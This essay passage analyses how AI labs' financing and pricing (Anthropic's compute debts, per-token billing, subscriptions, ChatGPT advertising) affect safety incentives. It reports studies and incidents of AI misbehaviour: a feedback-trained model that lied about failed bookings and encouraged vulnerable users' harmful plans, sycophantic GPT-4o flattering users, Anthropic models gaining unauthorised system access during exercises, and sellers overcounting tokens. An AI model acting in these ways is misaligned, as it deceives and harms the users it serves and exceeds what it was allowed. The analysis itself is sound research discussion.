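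Managers who have to increase sales by a quarter every three months will also find it hard to withdraw a popular product or hold back a finished one. Lenders can make missing a revenue target even more expensive. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in convertible notes from Anthropic to cover lease payments. UA.News reports that the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. This would cost another $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so it would get about $1.18 worth of shares for each dollar of debt. Delaying a release by a month could trigger these terms if Anthropic were already close to missing its target.

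A lab near default has another reason to take chances. Its shareholders keep the company if a risky release succeeds, but lose only nearly worthless shares if it ends in disaster. Creditors and the public would bear most of the damage from a disaster.

The argument is sound until its last step, that financial strain leads a lab to shorten a test or weaken a filter, which is an inference. Anthropic has warned investors about its liquidity, but that is not an admission that its bills have changed a decision about safety. Its circumstances in 2026 also removed much of the financial pressure.

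In 2026, Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. When a lab is turning people away, a filter that blocks one request frees chips for another, so the lab may lose almost nothing. Fixed bills become a problem when a lab has more capacity than demand. Even then, the effect on safety incentives would be mixed, because idle chips make it more expensive to delay a model but less expensive to test it.

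Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Even if sales stayed at $68 billion, the loss of $25 billion in the table would use up less than a fifth of that. If payments were then $116 billion a year and sales still hadn't grown, Anthropic would lose about $71 billion a year and run out of the remaining cash in a year and a half. The flotation and a sale of shares to business partners, from which Anthropic expected $84.6 billion after fees, would extend this to more than two and a half years. Anthropic could therefore easily withstand a delay of a few months, but not a long slump in demand.

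Anthropic can also end some of the contracts early. From early 2027 it can give three months' notice on the SpaceX deal, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity. But SpaceX, which develops competing models, can do the same, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the chips.

A lab that delayed a model could also, in principle, rent out its idle chips if its contracts allowed it. SpaceX already sells compute to Anthropic from the same data centres where it trains its own model, Grok, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). If only one lab had slowed down, it would probably find buyers, though they might well be its rivals. In an industry-wide slump, everyone would be trying to sell at once. Anthropic's TPUs would be especially hard to rent out because fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's chips, as an analyst at the rating agency KBRA points out.

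Fixed bills currently give Anthropic a weak reason to cut corners on safety, but that reason would become strong if sales fell well short of the forecast after 2027.

### Suppliers who are also investors and rivals

Amazon, like Google, is Anthropic's supplier, reseller, rival and part-owner. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and has an option to invest $20 billion more, according to Mint. Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the flotation. AMD has committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and expects to supply the company with more than $20 billion of computing capacity, so AMD may in effect pay for up to a quarter of its own sale.

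Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) compares them with the entanglements of the dot-com bubble, but also quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks today's companies are better funded and have more certain income.

These suppliers have mixed interests in safety because they would lose money as shareholders if a disaster ruined Anthropic, but they also sell it compute and earn more when it grows. Amazon's shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board, so its influence comes mainly through contracts. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a certain amount of computing capacity. If Anthropic chose to expand more slowly, it might have to wait for the money.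 Anthropic acknowledges that its suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and hopes that money from the flotation will give it more freedom to choose its equipment and lenders.

The same ties could spread losses. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect: share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay their debts, and suppliers would not receive the revenue they were promised. Google, for example, would lose on its Anthropic shares and its $121 billion cloud contract at the same time. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantees just as its customer stopped paying rent. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that such guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

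This could weaken safety because a government might hesitate to halt a dangerous model if the halt would also hurt banks and pension funds. A lab that expected a government rescue would also have less to fear from its own mistakes. The White House has tried to rule out such a rescue. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government could help to finance chips, the White House's top AI official, David Sacks, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI backtracked. It is unclear whether a government would hold to this position with hundreds of billions of dollars in linked debts at stake.

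### Whether high costs leave fewer rivals

Very few companies can commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. This could help safety, because a handful of labs can agree on a common precaution, and check that everyone follows it, more easily than dozens can. Having few rivals could also make it easier for Anthropic to slow down. Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

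Some parts of the market are already concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, according to Observer. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, based the estimate partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. But an agreement between these two labs would not be enough without Google, Meta and SpaceX, and Chinese developers would have little reason to wait.

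High fixed costs also make it harder for labs to keep an agreement to delay releases. If every lab promised to hold back its next model for three months, each would have chips it had already paid for and could use immediately by breaking the promise. The more idle capacity a lab had, the more it would gain by releasing first and taking the others' customers.

The barrier may also be lower than the totals suggest, because suppliers help labs raise the money. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, but lenders were willing to lend $63 billion for its chips with Broadcom guaranteeing the loans. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of capacity to leading labs by 2028, with OpenAI among the customers. A chipmaker benefits when many labs bid for its products, so it may be willing to finance a new one.

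## What charging by usage rewards

Anthropic must pay most of its compute bill even when customers use Claude very little, but its income rises and falls with their use. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by consumption, according to The Indian Express (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that consumption brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscriptions $789 million. A lab that charges by usage earns more when its models read and write more, whether or not the customer needed the extra text.

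### The parts of a token bill

Customers pay separately for input and output. Input is everything the model reads, including the request, attached documents and the results of searches or commands. Output is everything it writes, and it costs more per token. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

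Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its software. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it reads some files, runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. If the job takes 200,000 tokens of input and 50,000 of output, the bill is

(0.2 × $4) + (0.05 × $20) = $1.80.

If the model writes twice as much, the bill rises to $2.80, even if the fix is exactly the same.

The customer may never see much of that output. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Labs charge for this reasoning as output but often hide it or show only a summary. If 40,000 of the 50,000 output tokens were reasoning, they would account for $0.80 of the $1.80, and the customer would have to rely on the lab's count.

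Agents also reread the same text, because the model needs the history of the job at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the model has read 420,000 tokens after 20 steps and 1.64 million after 40, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input. Labs reduce this expense by caching (storing) recently read text and charging less to reuse it. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price and makes up three quarters of the 200,000 input tokens. The input then costs $0.26 instead of $0.80.

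To check a bill, a customer would need to know the amounts of new input, cached input, visible output and hidden reasoning, all of which the seller measures. Resellers also gain from longer answers. Reuters calculates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025.

### When the seller influences the quantity

A lab that charges by usage also influences how much its customers use, whereas an electricity company leaves that to the household. The lab's training largely determines how long the model's answers are, and the lab sets the default amount of reasoning. The lab also counts the tokens, and the customer sees an answer and a total. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party can act at another's expense without the other being able to observe it.

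The crudest way to exploit per-token pricing would be to miscount the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can build the same word from different sets of tokens. If the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the seller can report four and charge double for the same text, at no extra cost.

One defence would be to make sellers publish the probability that the model gave to each token, so that customers could spot implausible splits. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable plausible split is then computationally intractable in general, but they also found a shortcut that still lets a seller overcharge. Their program splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the result, and reports the true count if it could not. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, the program could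 overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model sampled from almost all its possible next tokens, and by only 0.28% under a stricter setting. The tests used small open-weight models at settings that make the text unusually varied. They show what a dishonest seller could do, but are not evidence that any lab does it.

Charging by the character would remove the temptation to misreport tokens, since customers can count characters themselves. If every character costs the same, it is the only scheme based on adding up token prices that gives the seller nothing to gain from misreporting. The seller's margin would vary, because some text needs more tokens per character, but the seller could set the price to keep its average margin unchanged. However, the proof holds only for a fixed text. A lab that charged by the character would still earn more from a wordy answer, and nobody outside the lab could count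 the characters in hidden reasoning.

An outside auditor could also catch false token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests a scheme in which the auditor sends the seller a series of prompts and uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer should have taken. An honest seller's counts are sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it, so the differences tend to cancel out. A dishonest seller's differences add up until the auditor has enough evidence of cheating. In the tests, the auditor needed fewer than about 70 answers to catch a dishonest seller, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which a lab may refuse to give unless the law requires it.

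Neither remedy addresses unnecessary tokens that are counted honestly, which are probably the bigger problem. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) argues that sellers gain from adding computation to an answer even when it does little to improve the quality.

Whether they can get away with it depends partly on the default settings. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a single seller that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user can keep the default, change it or leave. More reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, but each additional token helps less than the one before. A user who chooses freely stops when

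v × A × b × e^(−br) = p + w.

Here v is the value of a correct answer, A is the most that reasoning can add to the chance of getting one, b is how quickly the gains run out, and r is the number of reasoning tokens. On the right, p is the price of a token and w is the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and reasoning can raise accuracy from 50% towards 90%, with each thousand tokens closing about 39% of the remaining gap to 90%. Tokens cost $20 per million, and the user doesn't mind waiting. (Apart from the price, these figures are invented.) The user would choose about 4,600 tokens and get 86% accuracy. If leaving the settings alone is worth 2 cents to the user, the seller can set the default as high as 7,000 tokens, about 50% more, before the user bothers to change it. At that point the extra 2,400 tokens cost the user 4.8 cents and raise the answer's expected value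 by 2.8 cents, so the net loss equals the 2 cents that leaving the settings alone is worth.

Gundogan and colleagues prove that the default has no effect if convenience is worth nothing, because any user who stays gets the amount of reasoning he would have picked himself. But their user knows exactly how accuracy depends on reasoning, which real customers seldom do, so defaults presumably have more effect in practice than in the model. The seller in the model also cares about accuracy and about its own costs from slow answers, however, so it doesn't always want a longer default.

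A different contract could reduce the temptation without auditing. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) studies a monopolist whose customers know what each task is worth to them, while the monopolist does not. The monopolist earns most from a menu that combines fixed fees with prices per token, with higher markups for heavier users. A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025), arrives at contracts in which customers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at production cost. Once the customer has paid for the budget, the seller makes no profit on an extra token, although a customer who runs out early may buy a bigger budget next time.

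In both versions the customer decides how to use the tokens, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that decides how much to read and write. Ordinary prices are also far above cost. At Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026, serving the $1.80 job would cost about 27 cents, and most of what the customer paid for any padding would be profit.

### Long runs and human approvals

Usage pricing might also encourage labs to build agents that work for hours without asking for permission. When an agent asks to run a command, it stops using tokens until someone answers, and that person may refuse. A lab that charges by the token therefore has a commercial reason to make such requests rare. Fewer requests can make agents less safe, because a request is often the last chance for a person to catch a mistake before it does damage.

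Customers' use of agents is growing. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says that companies are deploying more agents to complete more steps, and that tokens per task are rising. He cites July figures from Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and resells access to Claude. Token volume there rose 59%, and spending rose 37% even though the average price per token fell 13.6%.

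Some of this spending surprised the customers. Rolfes mentions a bill at Uber that the company reportedly considered far too high. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports an AI consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That story is second-hand and deserves some suspicion, since Anthropic was then earning only about $4 billion a month from all its customers.

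The growth in token use is well documented, but pricing's role in it is an inference. Users dislike interruptions however they pay, so the maker of a flat-fee product would also feel pressure to ask for approval less often. A good test would compare the same tool's approval settings before and after a change in billing.

Some coding tools moved from flat fees to metered billing in 2026, but long agent runs may have caused that change rather than resulted from it. On a flat fee, every additional hour of agent time costs the toolmaker money, so it has a reason to impose limits. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes AI use as still partly subsidised and says that new usage limits at Anthropic frustrated many customers. Under metering, the customer pays for the additional time and so has the reason to cut a run short, but this limits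 runs only if someone at the customer is watching the bill.

There is better evidence that long unattended runs can be dangerous. The Indian Express reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one case the model obtained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed a badly configured test environment. These exercises are a reason to want human checks, but they do not show that usage pricing removes those checks, because no customer was paying by the token.

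Charging by usage can even help pay for some precautions. If an agent reviews its own work before finishing, or a second model inspects every risky command, a lab that charges a flat fee pays for those tokens out of its margin, while a lab that charges by usage can bill the customer for them. Usage pricing would then favour precautions that consume tokens over those that make the agent wait for a person. Labs might therefore come to prefer automated review to human approval, even where a human would do it better.

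### Why padding may not pay

Customers ultimately care what a finished job costs. A company can run the same hundred tasks on two models and divide each bill by the number of successes, without knowing how many tokens the tasks needed. This comparison largely protects a big customer with repetitive work, but it helps much less if every task is different or if mistakes take months to show up.

Customers had begun to complain loudly about their bills by the time Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% had reported that AI cut their costs by less than 10%. Forrester says some organisations had already pulled back, and advises companies to avoid long contracts and consider using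 several models.

Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, though The Indian Express adds that some large ones have committed to a minimum. A few are openly reluctant to commit. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". It is harder to tell how many customers have switched. thezvi partly blames weaker models for Anthropic's slower third quarter, but also mentions claims that usage is seasonally low in those months.

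Competition works only if customers compare whole bills. Velasco and colleagues warn in their paper on overcharging that a dishonest seller could advertise a price per token 20% below a rival's, report 25% more tokens and earn the same amount from each answer. A customer who compared only the advertised prices would choose the dishonest seller.

Anthropic's marketing suggests that it worries about customers' total bills. The company claims that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. But its price per token is only 20% lower than that of Opus 5, which Morningstar lists at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the claim refers to customers' bills, the rest of the saving must come from using about a quarter fewer tokens. A job that used 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens on Opus 5 cost $2.25, and would cost $1.35 with a quarter fewer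 tokens at the new prices.

A lab that only wanted to sell as many tokens as possible would be unlikely to advertise a 40% saving. But that is the seller's own figure, and the saving on any particular job may be quite different. If it refers to Anthropic's serving costs, customers might see less of the benefit. Cheaper jobs also don't necessarily reduce sales. Anthropic would earn as much as before if customers ran two thirds more jobs, and judging by Vercel's figures, usage can grow that fast when prices fall.

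A lab with more demand than capacity has little to gain from padding its output with unneeded tokens. Suppose it can produce 100 billion output tokens a day and sells them all at $20 per million, earning $2 million. At 50,000 tokens per job, it completes 2 million jobs. If it padded each job to 100,000 tokens, it would still earn $2 million, but it would complete only half as many jobs and turn the other customers away. It would do better to make each token more useful and charge more for it.

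Anthropic was in this position for much of 2026, but that may change once the data centres it has reserved begin to open. Extra tokens cost almost nothing to generate on idle chips, so padding would be most profitable when the lab is struggling to cover its fixed costs.

### Growth from existing customers

Investors watch net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including those who have since left. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, so for every $100 the group had spent a year earlier, it was now spending about $900. If that ratio held for the whole third quarter, customers from a year earlier accounted for roughly $12 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue that quarter.

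The measure does not show why they spent more. A company may have given Claude to more of its staff or found new work for it, or its agents may have used more tokens on the same work. Only the last could be a sign of padding, but the measure rises in every case, so a lab that wants to impress shareholders has a reason to welcome all three.

The five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express. Their share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, even though each spent more than ever. They paid an average of about $700 million each in the third quarter. In the previous section's example with annual sales of $127 billion, losing one customer that accounts for about 4% of sales, the average for these five in the third quarter, would reduce operating profit by about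 25%.

A customer of that size can afford to audit its bills and can insist on whatever controls it wants. It might demand more human approvals to protect its own systems. It might also press Anthropic to relax a safeguard that slows the customer's work and mainly protects people outside the company. Anthropic would find either request hard to refuse.

Usage pricing also makes it more expensive to ban customers who break the rules. Banning a heavy user on a flat fee would save far more in compute than it lost in revenue, but under metered billing the heaviest users are the most valuable. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. Some of these breaches were presumably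 commercial rather than dangerous, and Anthropic expects this share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves.

### Paying for finished work

Rolfes expects usage pricing to give way to a price for each completed task. If the lab charged a fixed amount for fixing a bug, it would have to pay for any wasted tokens itself, including those used by a runaway agent. Customers would no longer need to check the token count.

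*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) works out how such a contract could deter a different kind of cheating, in which the seller charges for its best model but secretly uses a cheaper one. An automatic check scores each answer, and the payment depends on the score. If an answer can only pass or fail, the best contract pays only for a pass.

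The payment has to be large enough to make the better model worth using. Suppose it passes 80% of the time and the cheaper one 60%, and that the better model costs the seller 2 cents more per answer. (These figures are invented.) The payment for each pass must then be at least

2 cents ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 10 cents.

If the cheaper model passed 75% of the time, the minimum would be 40 cents. Buyers therefore pay most for honesty when the models' results are hard to tell apart. Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in test results for three sizes of Code Llama, a family of open-weight programming models. The contract was more expensive for the easier problems because the models' pass rates were closer. A buyer who did not know the seller's exact costs had to pay about 15% more to be safe.

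The result depends on how reliably the check catches wrong answers. The easier set had three automatic tests per problem and the harder one an average of 7.7, and a program can pass three tests and still be wrong. Saig and colleagues also assume that the seller can only choose among existing models. A real lab trains its models too, and it could unintentionally train one to pass the check without doing the work.

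In another invented example, a lab receives $5 for every job that passes the customer's check. Careful work costs the lab $1.50 per job and passes 90% of the time, so the lab earns an average of $3.00. Hasty work costs $0.30 and passes 70% of the time because much of it looks finished, so the lab earns an average of $3.20. The customer would have to reject more than about a third of the hasty jobs before careful work earned the lab more. Metered billing instead tempts the lab to do more work than the job needs.

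Payment by outcome could also weaken some precautions. The lab would have to pay for automated reviews itself, whereas under metered billing it could charge the customer for them, and waiting for human approval would delay its fee. Velasco and colleagues' paper on test-time compute proposes an auction instead, in which sellers bid a price and an expected quality, and the customer pays in proportion to how much more value the winner provides than the runner-up. This would discourage sellers from adding computation that barely improves the answer. But the customer would still decide what counts as value, so an agent that finishes the customer's job by damaging somebody else's system could win the auction and collect the fee.

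## What subscriptions and advertising reward

Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many questions they ask, and people on a free plan pay nothing. The lab pays to run the model for both groups, so padding their answers would only add to its costs. Its incentives depend on what makes people keep a subscription or upgrade to one, and on whether it sells advertising.

### What an extra message earns

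Suppose answering a message costs the lab half a cent, and advertising, where the lab sells it, brings in an average of 0.8 cents per message. These figures are invented. The table shows the lab's monthly profit from one person.

| Plan | 400 messages a month | 800 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $18.00 | $16.00 |
| Free, without advertising | −$2.00 | −$4.00 |
| Free, with advertising | $1.20 | $2.40 |

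Only advertising makes the extra messages profitable in themselves. On a subscription they cost the lab $2, so it has a reason to cap heavy use. But people tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for 20 months and is worth

$18 × 20 = $360.

If a friendlier model cuts cancellations to 4%, she stays for 25 months. Even if she also sends twice as many messages, she is now worth

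$16 × 25 = $400.

The friendlier model would lose the lab money only if the subscriber sent more than 1,120 messages a month. A flat fee therefore gives the lab a reason to make its product a habit, as long as serving that habit doesn't cost too much.

A free plan without advertising loses money on every message. The lab recovers the money only if some users upgrade or bring the product to work, so it wants the free version to be good enough to like but too limited for regular use.

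### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI published two explanations within days of withdrawing the update. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details.

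Late in training, the model writes answers to sample prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

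The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares the results with the old one, the small group that tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

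*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to this version, which OpenAI called HH internally. By then, the ChatGPT team considered how often people returned an important measure. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

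OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, from March, also flattered people, but OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose the version's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company promised to block future releases over this kind of behaviour, even if user tests looked good.

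The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

### Experiments on flattery and feedback

If people prefer a model that harms their judgement, a lab that competes for users has a reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a preference. It first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

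They then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, for eight rounds. One chatbot treated the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. Both were GPT-4o with different instructions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

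In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. People felt 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The experiments show that people prefer flattery to disapproval, but a lab's choice isn't quite between those two. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and a tactful, even-handed one might have lost fewer users than the critical one. They also asked people after a single conversation whether they would return, and the answers are a poor guide to who will still be paying in six months.

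Training on users' reactions can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other models played its users and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on those ratings over several rounds. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded it for agreeing.

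In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested a version where only 2% of users were vulnerable, with hints in their backgrounds that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a model would score higher in an A/B test that compares average approval, because a few users like it more and the rest notice no difference.

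Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead. They used simulated users and a model that was small even for 2024, and they chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour. Their results therefore show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is in commercial products.

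### Usage targets after GPT-5

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less inclined to validate its users. Many disliked its colder manner, and the backlash forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

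Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. He also wanted "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. The Journal traced much of GPT-4o's popularity to such signals. According to a Journal passage quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning.

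Making the models warmer again may have helped the business. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, says that GPT-5 allegedly slowed ChatGPT's growth and that the "warmer" GPT-5.1 and 5.2 reportedly restored it. By early 2026, ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, and Altman told staff that it was growing by 10% a month.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. OpenAI released the warmer models in November and December 2025, the same two months that ChatGPT's web traffic fell, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Traffic recovered in January but stayed below its October peak, which came two months after GPT-5's release. Google had meanwhile launched a strong new model and a popular image generator, so competition could account for some of the decline. ChatGPT's renewed growth also can't have continued at the pace Altman described.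 At 10% a month, it would have passed a billion weekly users within about a month, but it only came close in the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

People did not spend much more time with the chatbot in 2025 either. Epoch AI puts average use of the ChatGPT app at 17 minutes a day in November, about 6% more than in March. OpenAI's managers may well have believed that a warmer chatbot would bring growth, but the public figures don't show whether they were right.

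### Whether revenue caused the flattery

Advertising cannot explain the April 2025 update, because ChatGPT carried no ads until 2026. A lab can also train a flattering model without any commercial motive. Nobody earned money from the simulated users in the 2024 experiment, and the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from companies with very different businesses. Anyone can download and run seven of those models without paying the developer. Any lab that trains a model on human approval risks producing flattery by accident, and OpenAI's explanation that several changes interacted badly is believable.

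Commercial goals do more to explain why OpenAI released the update. A team with a growth target has a reason to trust users' approval over its testers' doubts. But a charity might have made the same decision, since people also return to a product because it is useful. OpenAI gives this as its reason for tracking how often they return.

OpenAI's next actions support both explanations. It withdrew the update within days, even though its own test had linked the update to more frequent use, and it later replaced GPT-4o with a less agreeable model. A company that cared only about usage would probably have done neither, although the public complaints also threatened OpenAI's reputation. Then growth slowed, and OpenAI made its models warmer. The October message is the best evidence that commercial pressure affected ChatGPT's personality, because it presented the safer model's failure to connect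 with users as a business problem. Altman said that month that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so the company may have thought it could make the change safely.

OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter by showing whether it has ever released a version that was better for users but brought fewer of them back.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising could weaken a lab's incentive to limit heavy use, which may harm some users. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although lonely or troubled people may simply use it more. When users pay a flat fee, the lab saves money by persuading the heaviest users to stop for the day. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, but a break would lose the lab money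 if each message earned more from advertising than it cost to serve.

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18, but in January 2026 he confirmed that it was coming to ChatGPT, citing the cost of infrastructure. OpenAI promised to label advertisements and keep them separate, not to let them influence answers, and never to sell conversations to advertisers. Users can turn off personalisation. The company also committed to putting long-term value for users ahead of short-term revenue.

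OpenAI shows advertisements only on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. When it began testing them, it said people on the free plan could opt out by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI offsets the cost of the free plan through either advertising or lower use, and both the advertisements and the tighter limit give people a reason to upgrade.

The promises mainly limit advertisers' influence on answers and their access to user data. Only the general commitment to long-term value covers how much ChatGPT prompts users to continue a conversation. Even when no advertiser has influenced an answer, it can still end with a question meant mainly to get another reply.

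ChatGPT's advertising business reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in booked advertising revenue for 2026. That total is hard to reconcile with the run rate, because revenue in the last four months of the year would have to come in at about six times the August pace. "Booked" may refer to orders that advertisers have placed but not yet paid for.

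Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is only about $1 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the reports on OpenAI's inference spending are right, free use cost about $3.9 billion in 2025, and advertising at the August pace would have covered roughly a quarter of that. OpenAI was probably still losing money on the average free message, so it had less reason to prolong free conversations than the lab in the table. Advertisers presumably value a conversation about which laptop to buy far more than one about loneliness, so OpenAI could earn more by steering people towards shopping than by keeping them talking.

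In March, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of the ads, but it has not shown how sensitive its measures are. Some advertising agencies complained in August that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Disappointed advertisers could push OpenAI to work ads more closely into conversations. In September, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and in October it said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

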